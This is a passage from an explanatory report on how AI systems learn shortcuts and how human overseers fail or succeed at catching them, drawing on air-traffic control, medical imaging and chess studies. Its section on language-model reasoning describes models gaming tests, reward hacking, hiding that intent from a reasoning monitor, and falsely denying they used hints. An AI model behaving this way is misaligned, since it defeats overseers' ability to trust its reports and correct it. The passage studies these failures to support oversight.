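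The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, accepted that such patterns can be predictive but questioned whether they must be features of the world. Some may be artefacts of the way a network processes its input, much as a lens flare in a photograph is an artefact of the camera. Someone who understands how flares form can use one to work out where the light was, but someone who mistakes it for an object in the sky will be misled.

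The two positions are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the patterns predict the labels of new images from the same collection, as a shortcut also would. Buckner asked what makes the patterns predictive and when people could rely on them for science. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues weakens one common argument against a strange answer, because it shows that a pattern can be useful even if no person can see it. But it doesn't show that the pattern will hold in a different collection, so it gives an overseer no general reason to trust such answers.

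### Eliciting latent knowledge

Some researchers hope to avoid the overseer's problem by finding out what a system represents internally, regardless of what it reports. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Multicore, quotes a standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may need to represent the tampering to predict the picture, but a person who sees only the picture would not know about it. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents about events off camera.

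In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then fitted probes to the models' internal activity on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method averaged an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the models' own answers. The models' answers to Alice's hard questions averaged 0.80, so the probes recovered much, but not all, of what the models could do.

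In one of their data sets, the task was to judge how two sentences were logically related. Bob's wrong answers depended on a familiar shortcut, whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". A model trained on Alice's and Bob's answers could represent both the correct answer and the shortcut's. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the model could produce right answers because it gave them when Alice's name appeared.

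An overseer cannot assume this of a system that has learned only a shortcut. The crossing network learned only the recorded rate of loss, and many combinations of danger and attention could produce the same rate. A perfect method for reading its internal activity might recover its estimate of 1 in 10,000 and show that the estimate depends on the crossing being busy. That would help expose the shortcut, but it would not reveal the true danger of 1 in 20.

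If engineers also trained the model to predict the path of every aircraft when no controller intervenes, it might represent how close the two aircraft will come, even if its safety score did not depend on that distance. An overseer would have to find out whether the model represents this distance before trying to extract it.

Extraction is also a learning problem, with the same risk of shortcuts. Mallen and Belrose explain that the main difficulty is finding internal patterns that stay reliable on questions whose answers people cannot check. They also argue that even a probe no more accurate than other sources can be useful if it makes different mistakes. In the disagreement calculation, a second source that usually failed on different cases from the first would give the controller a reason to look again at the subgroup.

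### Overruling a correct system

Rejecting every surprising answer would be a mistake too. In the disagreement calculation, a controller who always overruled the system would reject 4,950 right answers to avoid 950 wrong ones. The controller would also get little feedback on those decisions. Two aircraft pass safely both when a turn prevents a loss of separation and when they would have passed safely without it, so an unnecessary turn can seem justified.

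In chess, expert principles can lead people away from the better move. In one position studied by Schut and colleagues, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduced the immediate pressure and gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept the advantage.

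Even grandmasters, the strongest class of chess players, miss such moves. In another position, a grandmaster brought out a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn move that weakened the enemy king. That weakness could later justify giving up the queen. This is only indirect evidence about how overseers behave, because the grandmaster was choosing a move rather than deciding whether to accept a machine's advice.

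### What could separate the cases

The most useful evidence is a successful prediction about something new that a shortcut would not also predict. A shortcut would usually predict more data of the original kind too. Delavari and colleagues ran a better test when they moved from the network's answers to measurements of blood vessels, which could have turned out the same in both sexes. Hill, of the knee study, told Dartmouth Health that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when people use models to discover new medical patterns.

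The two explanations of a low crossing score also lead to different predictions. If a procedure keeps the aircraft apart, a million pairs at the busy crossings would include only 5,000 conflicts, and controllers would resolve about 4,900 of them. If close watching explains the low rate, controllers would have to resolve about 49,900. Radio recordings should therefore contain roughly ten times as many necessary instructions in the second case, although analysts would have to allow for precautionary ones. Collecting this evidence would not reduce safety, because the recordings are of work the controllers have already done.

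A mechanism can explain why a pattern should continue to hold. For the crossing, it might be a published rule that separates the two streams of traffic by height, along with evidence that aircraft follow it. But people can easily think of mechanisms after seeing a result, as the rival explanations of the face classifier show, so the mechanism needs its own test. Images that highlight where a model focuses are not enough for that test. *Mask of Truth* warns that in photographs of the eye, a model can focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

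Overseers also should not reject every pattern that lacks an explanation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65% accuracy. A network may therefore play well using patterns that do not closely match human ideas. People can still trust it in chess because they can check the results.

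Teaching offers a way to examine a pattern without first having to put it into words. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in AlphaZero by comparing the line of play it chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that is as sparse as possible while satisfying

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step of the two lines. Here *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity along the rejected one. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the condition means that the concept is at least as strongly present in the line AlphaZero preferred. For concepts that a plan tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

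Most of the candidate concepts were of no use for teaching. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were no more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

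Finally, they taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

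Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general rather than taught them particular concepts. The study also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the scores measure only agreement with AlphaZero. That standard is reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than any human, but Delavari and colleagues used a stricter one, comparing the eye doctors' answers with each patient's recorded sex.

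The difference is crucial for shortcuts, which are often easy to teach. Controllers could learn within minutes that the crossing network gives low scores at busy crossings, and could then predict its scores for new pairs almost perfectly. If the service took this agreement as proof that the lesson was true, it would pass the network's error on to its staff. To test the lesson, the service would have to compare the controllers' answers with what happens to aircraft when nobody intervenes.

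## Why people overseeing the system accept the error

Controllers can learn the crossing network's mistake without being taught it, simply by using the score every day and seeing nothing go wrong. Psychologists studied this kind of misplaced trust in autopilots and alarms long before machine learning became common, and found it in attentive professionals as well as careless ones.

### Automation bias and complacency

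Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice too readily, takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice without checking other available information, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues argue that incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. They studied the first time the automation failed after a run of correct advice, when people have had the most reason to relax. A low crossing score can cause both problems, because controllers read it as advice to leave a pair of aircraft alone and then have less reason to keep checking them.

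*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A controller with fifteen aircraft on the screen has to save time somewhere. Spending less of it on pairs of aircraft that a reliable tool has cleared is sensible, though it is easy to mistake for laziness.

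Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with a tool that pointed out conflicts. The simulation was based on Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose more of their own routes. In the first experiment, the tool was reliable, and controllers performed better with less mental effort. In the second, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. A tool that helps on average can therefore leave people worse off when it fails, though a result about one conflict doesn't show how often this would happen in actual use.

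Even a tool that makes no errors can draw attention away from other dangers. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between time spent looking at the tool's suggested conflicts and time spent searching for others. They describe the problem as far from resolved.

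### Rare and plausible errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Checking for rare errors also takes a lot of time. Suppose a tool wrongly calls a pair of aircraft safe once in 2,000 pairs, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. A controller who checked every pair would spend nearly 17 hours for each error the tool made. If the errors look plausible and a check catches only half of them, the controller would spend more than 33 hours for each error caught. Few controllers would keep that up, and their managers would probably tell them to stop.

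People notice errors by comparing an answer with what they expect. Anyone would question an aircraft's height of minus 300 feet. A shortcut's answers are consistent and within the normal range, so no single answer stands out. Someone who knows only the system's overall record also has good reason to defer to it, as the disagreement calculation showed.

People overseeing the system also accept the crossing score because careful controllers make it look right. Suppose the service displays the score for a trial period and tells controllers to keep working as before. Of every 10,000 pairs of aircraft at busy crossing points, 9,999 then pass safely, which matches the scores. To discover the error, controllers would have to count the 499 conflicts they resolved and work out what each pair would have done if they had not intervened.

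### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers sometimes reject a machine's advice, but their reasons may have little to do with whether it is wrong. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland. They first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About two weeks later, they repeated the scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points so that the controllers would not recognise the scenarios.

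Human controllers, not an algorithm, had produced all the advice. Half the suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. Controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and they responded to their own about a second faster. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, slightly under a quarter.

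Prejudice against machines might explain why controllers rejected their own work when they thought a computer had produced it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* by telling five experienced Swedish controllers that some suggestions came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the experiment could hardly have shown a difference in acceptance between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

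The same project gave a simpler explanation for the rejections. Fourteen controllers each faced the same conflict four times. They were fairly consistent about broad choices, such as whether to turn one aircraft behind or in front of the other, but less consistent about details, such as turning left or right. Some of the Irish controllers may have rejected a replay because they would have solved the problem differently that day, whoever had suggested the solution.

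In the crossing example, accepted suggestions are more worrying than rejected ones. Some of the experienced Swedish controllers reported accepting suggestions they disagreed with, and one reported having no reason to distrust the suggestions. In the Irish experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in the busier scenarios and 57% in the quieter ones. Controllers under pressure may therefore be most willing to accept advice at a busy crossing, where the score is most misleading. However, all the suggestions in these experiments were workable, so the results don't show how many unsafe ones controllers would have accepted.

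Westin warns that an adviser built to match a person's style could gain trust regardless of how reliable it was. Westin and colleagues had earlier suggested using this effect to teach controllers better solutions. A new system could imitate the controller at first, then depart from the controller's habits as trust grows. A shortcut can produce the same sequence without anyone planning it. The system builds trust by agreeing with the controller in many ordinary cases, and departs from the controller's judgement in the few cases where the system is wrong.

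### An adviser that fails in certain weather

Overseers might do better if they could learn when a system fails. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this with a simulated Mars mission. Volunteers recruited online had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. Each made a first decision, saw a recommendation from an "AI" that followed a fixed script, and then made a final decision. The "AI" was always right for one group of 90 people. For another 90, it was right in only 60% of cases and failed under a particular weather condition, which nobody told them about.

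The researchers also varied how much people knew about the mission. Some saw only charts of the proposed landing path. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of them had to answer questions about this information. When the adviser was wrong, people with more of this background were less likely to agree with it (*p* = 0.0006). Their final agreement with its wrong answers fell towards 40%, compared with zero for perfect judgement. Their stated trust in the adviser's abilities did not differ reliably from that of people who had seen less.

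It is less clear that they noticed the pattern. Srivastava and colleagues infer from the agreement rates that people understood the adviser's limits better, but the experiment did not directly test whether they could name the weather in which the adviser failed. People who could see a dust storm may have judged each landing better without learning anything about the adviser. Each person made only ten decisions, so they encountered about four errors.

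The researchers created favourable conditions for catching errors by making the mistakes frequent and detectable by novices, and by setting no time limit. But people who never saw the weather information could not connect the failures with it. Controllers using the crossing score are in a similar position, because the score fails when controllers pay less attention, and a radar screen doesn't show that.

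### Clinicians and biased models

Researchers have tested this more directly in medicine by showing clinicians predictions from models with deliberate shortcuts. In the trial *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a normal model and others from models with a built-in bias. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was at least 80 years old.

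Half the clinicians saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction. If explanations expose shortcuts, these maps should have helped clinicians reject the biased predictions.

| Help given to the clinician | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
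| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the normal model did good, and the heat maps barely reduced that harm. The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped some of them. The trial used written cases in an online survey, whereas clinicians at a bedside could have examined the patient or ordered another test. One common kind of explanation was a poor safeguard in this trial, but other kinds might work better.

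Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers chose the wrong suggestions themselves, so these numbers measure susceptibility to bad advice, not the accuracy of a real product.

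*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered critical evaluation of AI output. One randomly assigned group received correct advice from a language model on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians could ignore the advice, yet average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small and had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the training helped, but it does show that a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of it.

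Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the mood of reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon

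Controllers may instead need explanations that show the traffic in terms they already use. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* with two experimental programs, Hawk and Falcon, that issue instructions to simulated aircraft. Controllers commented aloud as they watched the programs work. Neither program is a neural network. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon searches for the most efficient set of plans for a group of aircraft.

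When controllers selected an aircraft, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, meaning the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. This helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, too little to matter, and concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. But they could not work out from the display why Hawk left another aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route.

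Hawk showed controllers what was relevant to one aircraft. Falcon also showed what it intended to do with all the others, and controllers appreciated seeing its complete plans but found them harder to read. Controllers adjusted their trust in both programs by watching them repeatedly. One said they became more negative about the program each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Controllers often thought the programs fell short of good controlling, so seeing more of a program's workings did not automatically make them trust it.

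Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't say how many people took part. The controllers were also watching for faults while researchers asked for their comments, and they had no traffic of their own to manage. The study therefore lacked the competing tasks that produce complacency, and it doesn't show how many rare errors controllers would catch during a normal shift.

The method may not work for a neural network either. Hawk's rules identify the relevant aircraft, so the display shows something the program used to make its decision. The crossing network doesn't identify what it used, so engineers would have to estimate what affected the score, using the methods described in a later section, and that estimate could be wrong. If it correctly showed that a busy crossing lowered the score, many controllers would object at once, but others might assume that the network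 had learned the effect of some protective procedure.

Some controllers may not want explanations. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, showed nine controllers a program's solutions in three forms. One showed only the solution, another added a map of safe and dangerous paths, and a third explained the solution step by step with alternatives. According to Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, controllers preferred the version without an explanation. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers about when they would want one. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and six wanted them for learning from the system. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own view. Skipping the explanation saves time, but if the controller and the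 system make the same error, the controller probably won't examine it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check single answers in real time from people who look for problems across many cases. An analyst in the second role can find the crossing error more easily, by comparing scores with the number of interventions at each crossing. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A controller is in this position when they must approve every score without the time to check it or the information that would reveal the error.

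### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which seems to give overseers the reasons that a bare score lacks. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which works through the problem before the final answer. Researchers call either kind of account faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer, but an unfaithful account can still be convincing.

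Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that the answer is probably B. A language model produces text in small pieces, and everything already in the conversation affects each new piece, so the remark makes both B and sentences that lead to B more likely. The model has learned from human writing, where arguments for an answer usually discuss the subject and seldom mention that somebody hinted at the answer. It can therefore write an ordinary argument for B that omits the hint. Training does little to prevent this, because developers normally have no record of the true causes to check the stated reasons against.

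Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long since replaced, several worked examples before each question. In one version, they reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question too, and wrote arguments to support it. Biasing cues reduced average accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points.

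One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, a model correctly connected the phrase with the 18-yard box in football. When the examples favoured the answer "implausible", it produced an argument that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. A reader who knew little about football might have accepted either argument. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

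Newer models trained on long reasoning do better, but they still often omit what influenced their answers. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's technical data. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint than when they acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

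In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments its explanations mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. By this report's definitions, this behavior is closer to reward hacking than to a shortcut, but an overseer reading the explanations would have the same difficulty detecting either.

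Planted hints can make the problem look more common than it is in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This test detects only biases that produce contradictory answers, so the low figure doesn't mean the rest of the model's explanations were faithful.

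Warning a model about hints solves part of the problem. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, Walden (2026) told models to watch for unusual material in the question. The models then often acknowledged the hint, but many denied using it, even when they were allowed to and changes in their answers showed that they had used it. "Lie" is a strong word for this, since the experiment doesn't establish that the models had an accurate account of their own processing to conceal. A false denial may still be worse for an overseer than silence, because a careful overseer would ask whether the model used the hint and would get a wrong answer.

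### Stated reasoning as a warning sign

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that an incomplete account can still be useful. An overseer, or a second model acting as a monitor, doesn't need to know every cause of an answer if the text reveals enough of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. The models it studied sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it sometimes continued to cheat without showing that intention in its reasoning.

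In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues explain that monitoring should work when a task is so hard that the model needs written steps. The text is then part of the computation, so the steps are difficult to hide. On tasks easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down, the text may be only a justification. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports supporting evidence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When researchers made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them in writing, the models almost always revealed that they were using them.

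Models also have limited control over their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Yueh-Han, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could follow rules about how they reasoned, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. This makes deliberate concealment in the reasoning less likely for now, though larger models had somewhat more control.

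These are good reasons to keep reading a model's reasoning, particularly when it plans a long series of actions. But reading it offers less protection against shortcuts, because a shortcut is often a cue, such as the style of a question or the position of an answer, that a model can use in a single step without writing anything down. Simple cues like these are what models have most clearly been shown to leave out of their written reasoning, while the strongest evidence for monitoring comes from behaviour that needs many steps. A model can also omit a cue without trying to hide it, so the finding that models are bad at concealment gives little reassurance here.

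Suppose the air traffic service adds a language model to explain each of the crossing network's scores. The language model would have no access to the real reason for a score, so it would be guessing from general knowledge of aviation. If the network gave a low score to a pair of aircraft at a busy crossing, the language model might offer the harmless explanation from the previous section, that a procedure separates the traffic by height. That is a reasonable guess, and a monitor would find nothing suspicious in it. The explanation would still be useful if the controller treated it as a claim to investigate.

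## Finding shortcuts by testing the system from outside

Engineers can look for shortcuts without knowing how a system works inside. They choose inputs where a shortcut and a sound rule would give different results, run the system on them, and check which result it gives. Ordinary held-out tests rarely contain enough of these inputs, so engineers have to find or make them.

### Lists of suspects and separate scores

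The easiest procedure starts with engineers asking people who know the work what tends to accompany the right answer in the data without being a reason for it. Controllers might suggest busy crossings, night shifts or particular routes. The engineers then sort the test cases by each suggestion and score every group separately.

A good list saves engineers a lot of checking. In the disagreement calculation, the system was right 99% of the time overall but only 40% of the time in a subgroup of 1 case in 100. If the list includes that subgroup, engineers can expose the problem by testing 50 cases from it. The system would get about 30 wrong, while a system that was 99% accurate there would usually get none or one wrong. If the list doesn't include it, they would have to check about 5,000 random cases to get 50 from the subgroup, and they would not know which ones belonged together.

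However, separate scores are calculated from the same recorded answers as the overall score, and the crossing network's predictions match those records at busy crossings too. Even if controllers had put busy crossings at the top of the list, this test would not have revealed a problem.

A suspected shortcut also needs testing case by case. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list possible shortcuts in multiple-choice medical questions that come with a picture, including correct options that are longer than the wrong ones, arrows drawn on the picture, and tubes or implants that reveal an earlier treatment. They treat each item only as a candidate because a chest tube, for example, may give away the answer to one question but be the subject of another.

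### Places and periods with different habits

Engineers can also run the unchanged system on data from a place with different working habits, as researchers did with the Indiana X-rays. An air traffic service could look in its own records for a period when controllers worked differently. Suppose that during a staff shortage one month, controllers missed 0.4% of the conflicts at busy crossings, twice the usual share. The rate of loss of separation there would double to 2 in 10,000, while the network's score stayed at 1 in 10,000. If 20,000 pairs passed through the busy crossings that month, the service would expect four losses when the score predicted two. But even if the score were right, chance would produce four or more losses about one time in seven. Losses of separation are so rare that the service would need many such months to tell whether the score was wrong.

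### Changing one feature

To test a cue, engineers take a real case, change only that cue, and compare the system's answers to the two versions. They have to keep everything that affects the right answer the same, and repeat the comparison over many cases.

Wang and colleagues did this with 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. A language model edited the options to remove the difference, and the tested models answered each version 20 times. Their accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on average. The edits might have made the questions harder, so the researchers also checked which wrong answers the models switched to. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This fits a preference for long, specific answers, although editing an option may also have made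 it more believable.

In the crossing example, engineers could change the entry for "busy crossing" from yes to no without changing the aircraft's positions, heights, headings or speeds. The score would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. This would show that the network treats a busy crossing as a sign of safety, but not that this is a mistake. A network trained where a protective procedure kept the aircraft apart would respond the same way.

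The test can also miss a shortcut. If the network recognises busy crossings from the aircraft's positions on the map, changing the entry may make no difference. Engineers would then have to move the whole encounter to a quieter part of the map while keeping the two aircraft in the same relative positions.

### Removing the evidence

In input removal, engineers instead take away the evidence that the task requires and leave everything else. If the system still does well, it must be getting the answers from what is left.

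For the crossing network, they could shuffle the positions, heights, headings and speeds among the pairs and leave only the entry for busy crossings unchanged. The data would then no longer show whether two aircraft were about to meet. But if the network had learned only to distinguish busy crossings from other places, its AUC would stay at about 0.58.

Researchers have recently applied this test to vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on picture questions from two medical journals, with and without the pictures. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the picture and 67.6% without it on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 86.6% and 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

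A written case history can be enough for a diagnosis, so these scores don't prove that the model used a shortcut. The researchers then selected 175 questions for which clinicians agreed that the picture was necessary. Without the picture, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly, while guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the picture fell to 20%. Irrelevant options should make a question easier for someone who knows the subject, so the model had probably relied on familiar combinations of questions and options. It may have memorised some of these combinations, since many are available online.

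*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures from questions without telling the models. Four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six collections of questions. That figure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the collections consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and a model that scored 70% with the scans could keep about 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. In a separate test, models often described details of pictures they had never received.

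Their other experiment is more convincing. They took a small language model that cannot process pictures and trained it on the questions and answers from a large collection about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same collection, it outperformed every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the training questions and the held-out questions must have contained the same cues to the answers.

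Testers may underestimate how much a model can do without the evidence, such as a picture, if they tell it that the evidence is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when Asadi and colleagues did this than when they asked the question as if the picture were there.

Accuracy can drop sharply without the picture for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions because it usually refused to answer, so its score reveals little about how it had answered with the picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this problem by swapping X-rays between patients. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular disease, and then answered the same questions about another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was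 either the same or the opposite. A perfect model would keep all its answers in the first case and change all of them in the second.

| Model | Correct answers changed when the new X-ray had the same answer | Correct answers changed when it had the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed slightly with the X-ray, but hardly more often when the correct answer changed than when it stayed the same. Gemma used the X-rays, but it kept nearly half its correct answers when a new X-ray made them wrong. The models fell into the same categories on X-rays from a second collection.

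Overall accuracy had hidden these differences. A language model that received no X-rays scored 55.3%, higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med, largely because it was right on 91.8% of the questions from a group in which the answer was always "yes". It was right on only 46.4% of those from a more balanced group. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The study tested only openly available systems, so it doesn't cover the strongest commercial models.

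Other work shows that the result depends heavily on how people write the questions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice task about volume without seeing any images, apparently because the options had a fixed layout. On tasks that depended on the images, removing them cut accuracy by up to 60 points. *SurgCheck* (2026) keeps the pictures of operations but removes the clues from the questions. A model trained on questions with clues did much worse at naming the surgical action and its target once the clues were gone. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a collection of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the images fell to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

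Some researchers use input removal to clean up existing tests. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three collections. The ranking of the models changed on two of the collections. But this method also discards many sound questions, because models can guess the right answer by chance. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The lower scores on the remaining questions therefore don't measure how much of the original accuracy came from shortcuts.

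### Replaying traffic without the controllers

None of these tests would show how dangerous the busy crossings are when controllers leave a pair of aircraft alone. To estimate that, engineers can replay the recorded traffic in a simulator without the controllers' later instructions.

For each pair, the replay starts when the network gave its score, before any controller acted to separate the two aircraft. Both aircraft continue on their planned routes in the recorded wind, obeying published height limits and any instructions they already have. The simulator calculates the horizontal and vertical distances between them every few seconds and counts a loss of separation if both fall below the minima at once.

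Suppose two aircraft at the same height are flying towards a crossing at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 40 miles west of it and heading east, and the other is 43 miles south of it and heading north. After *t* minutes, the distance between them is

*d* = √((40 − 8*t*)² + (43 − 8*t*)²)

The aircraft are closest after about 5.2 minutes, when they are 2.1 miles apart. The replay counts this as a loss of separation, though in the records a controller may have turned one of them long before then.

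The service replays 10,000 pairs from busy crossings and 10,000 from elsewhere:

| | Busy crossing points | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that the network's scores predict | 1 | 2 |
| Losses in the replay | 500 | 100 |
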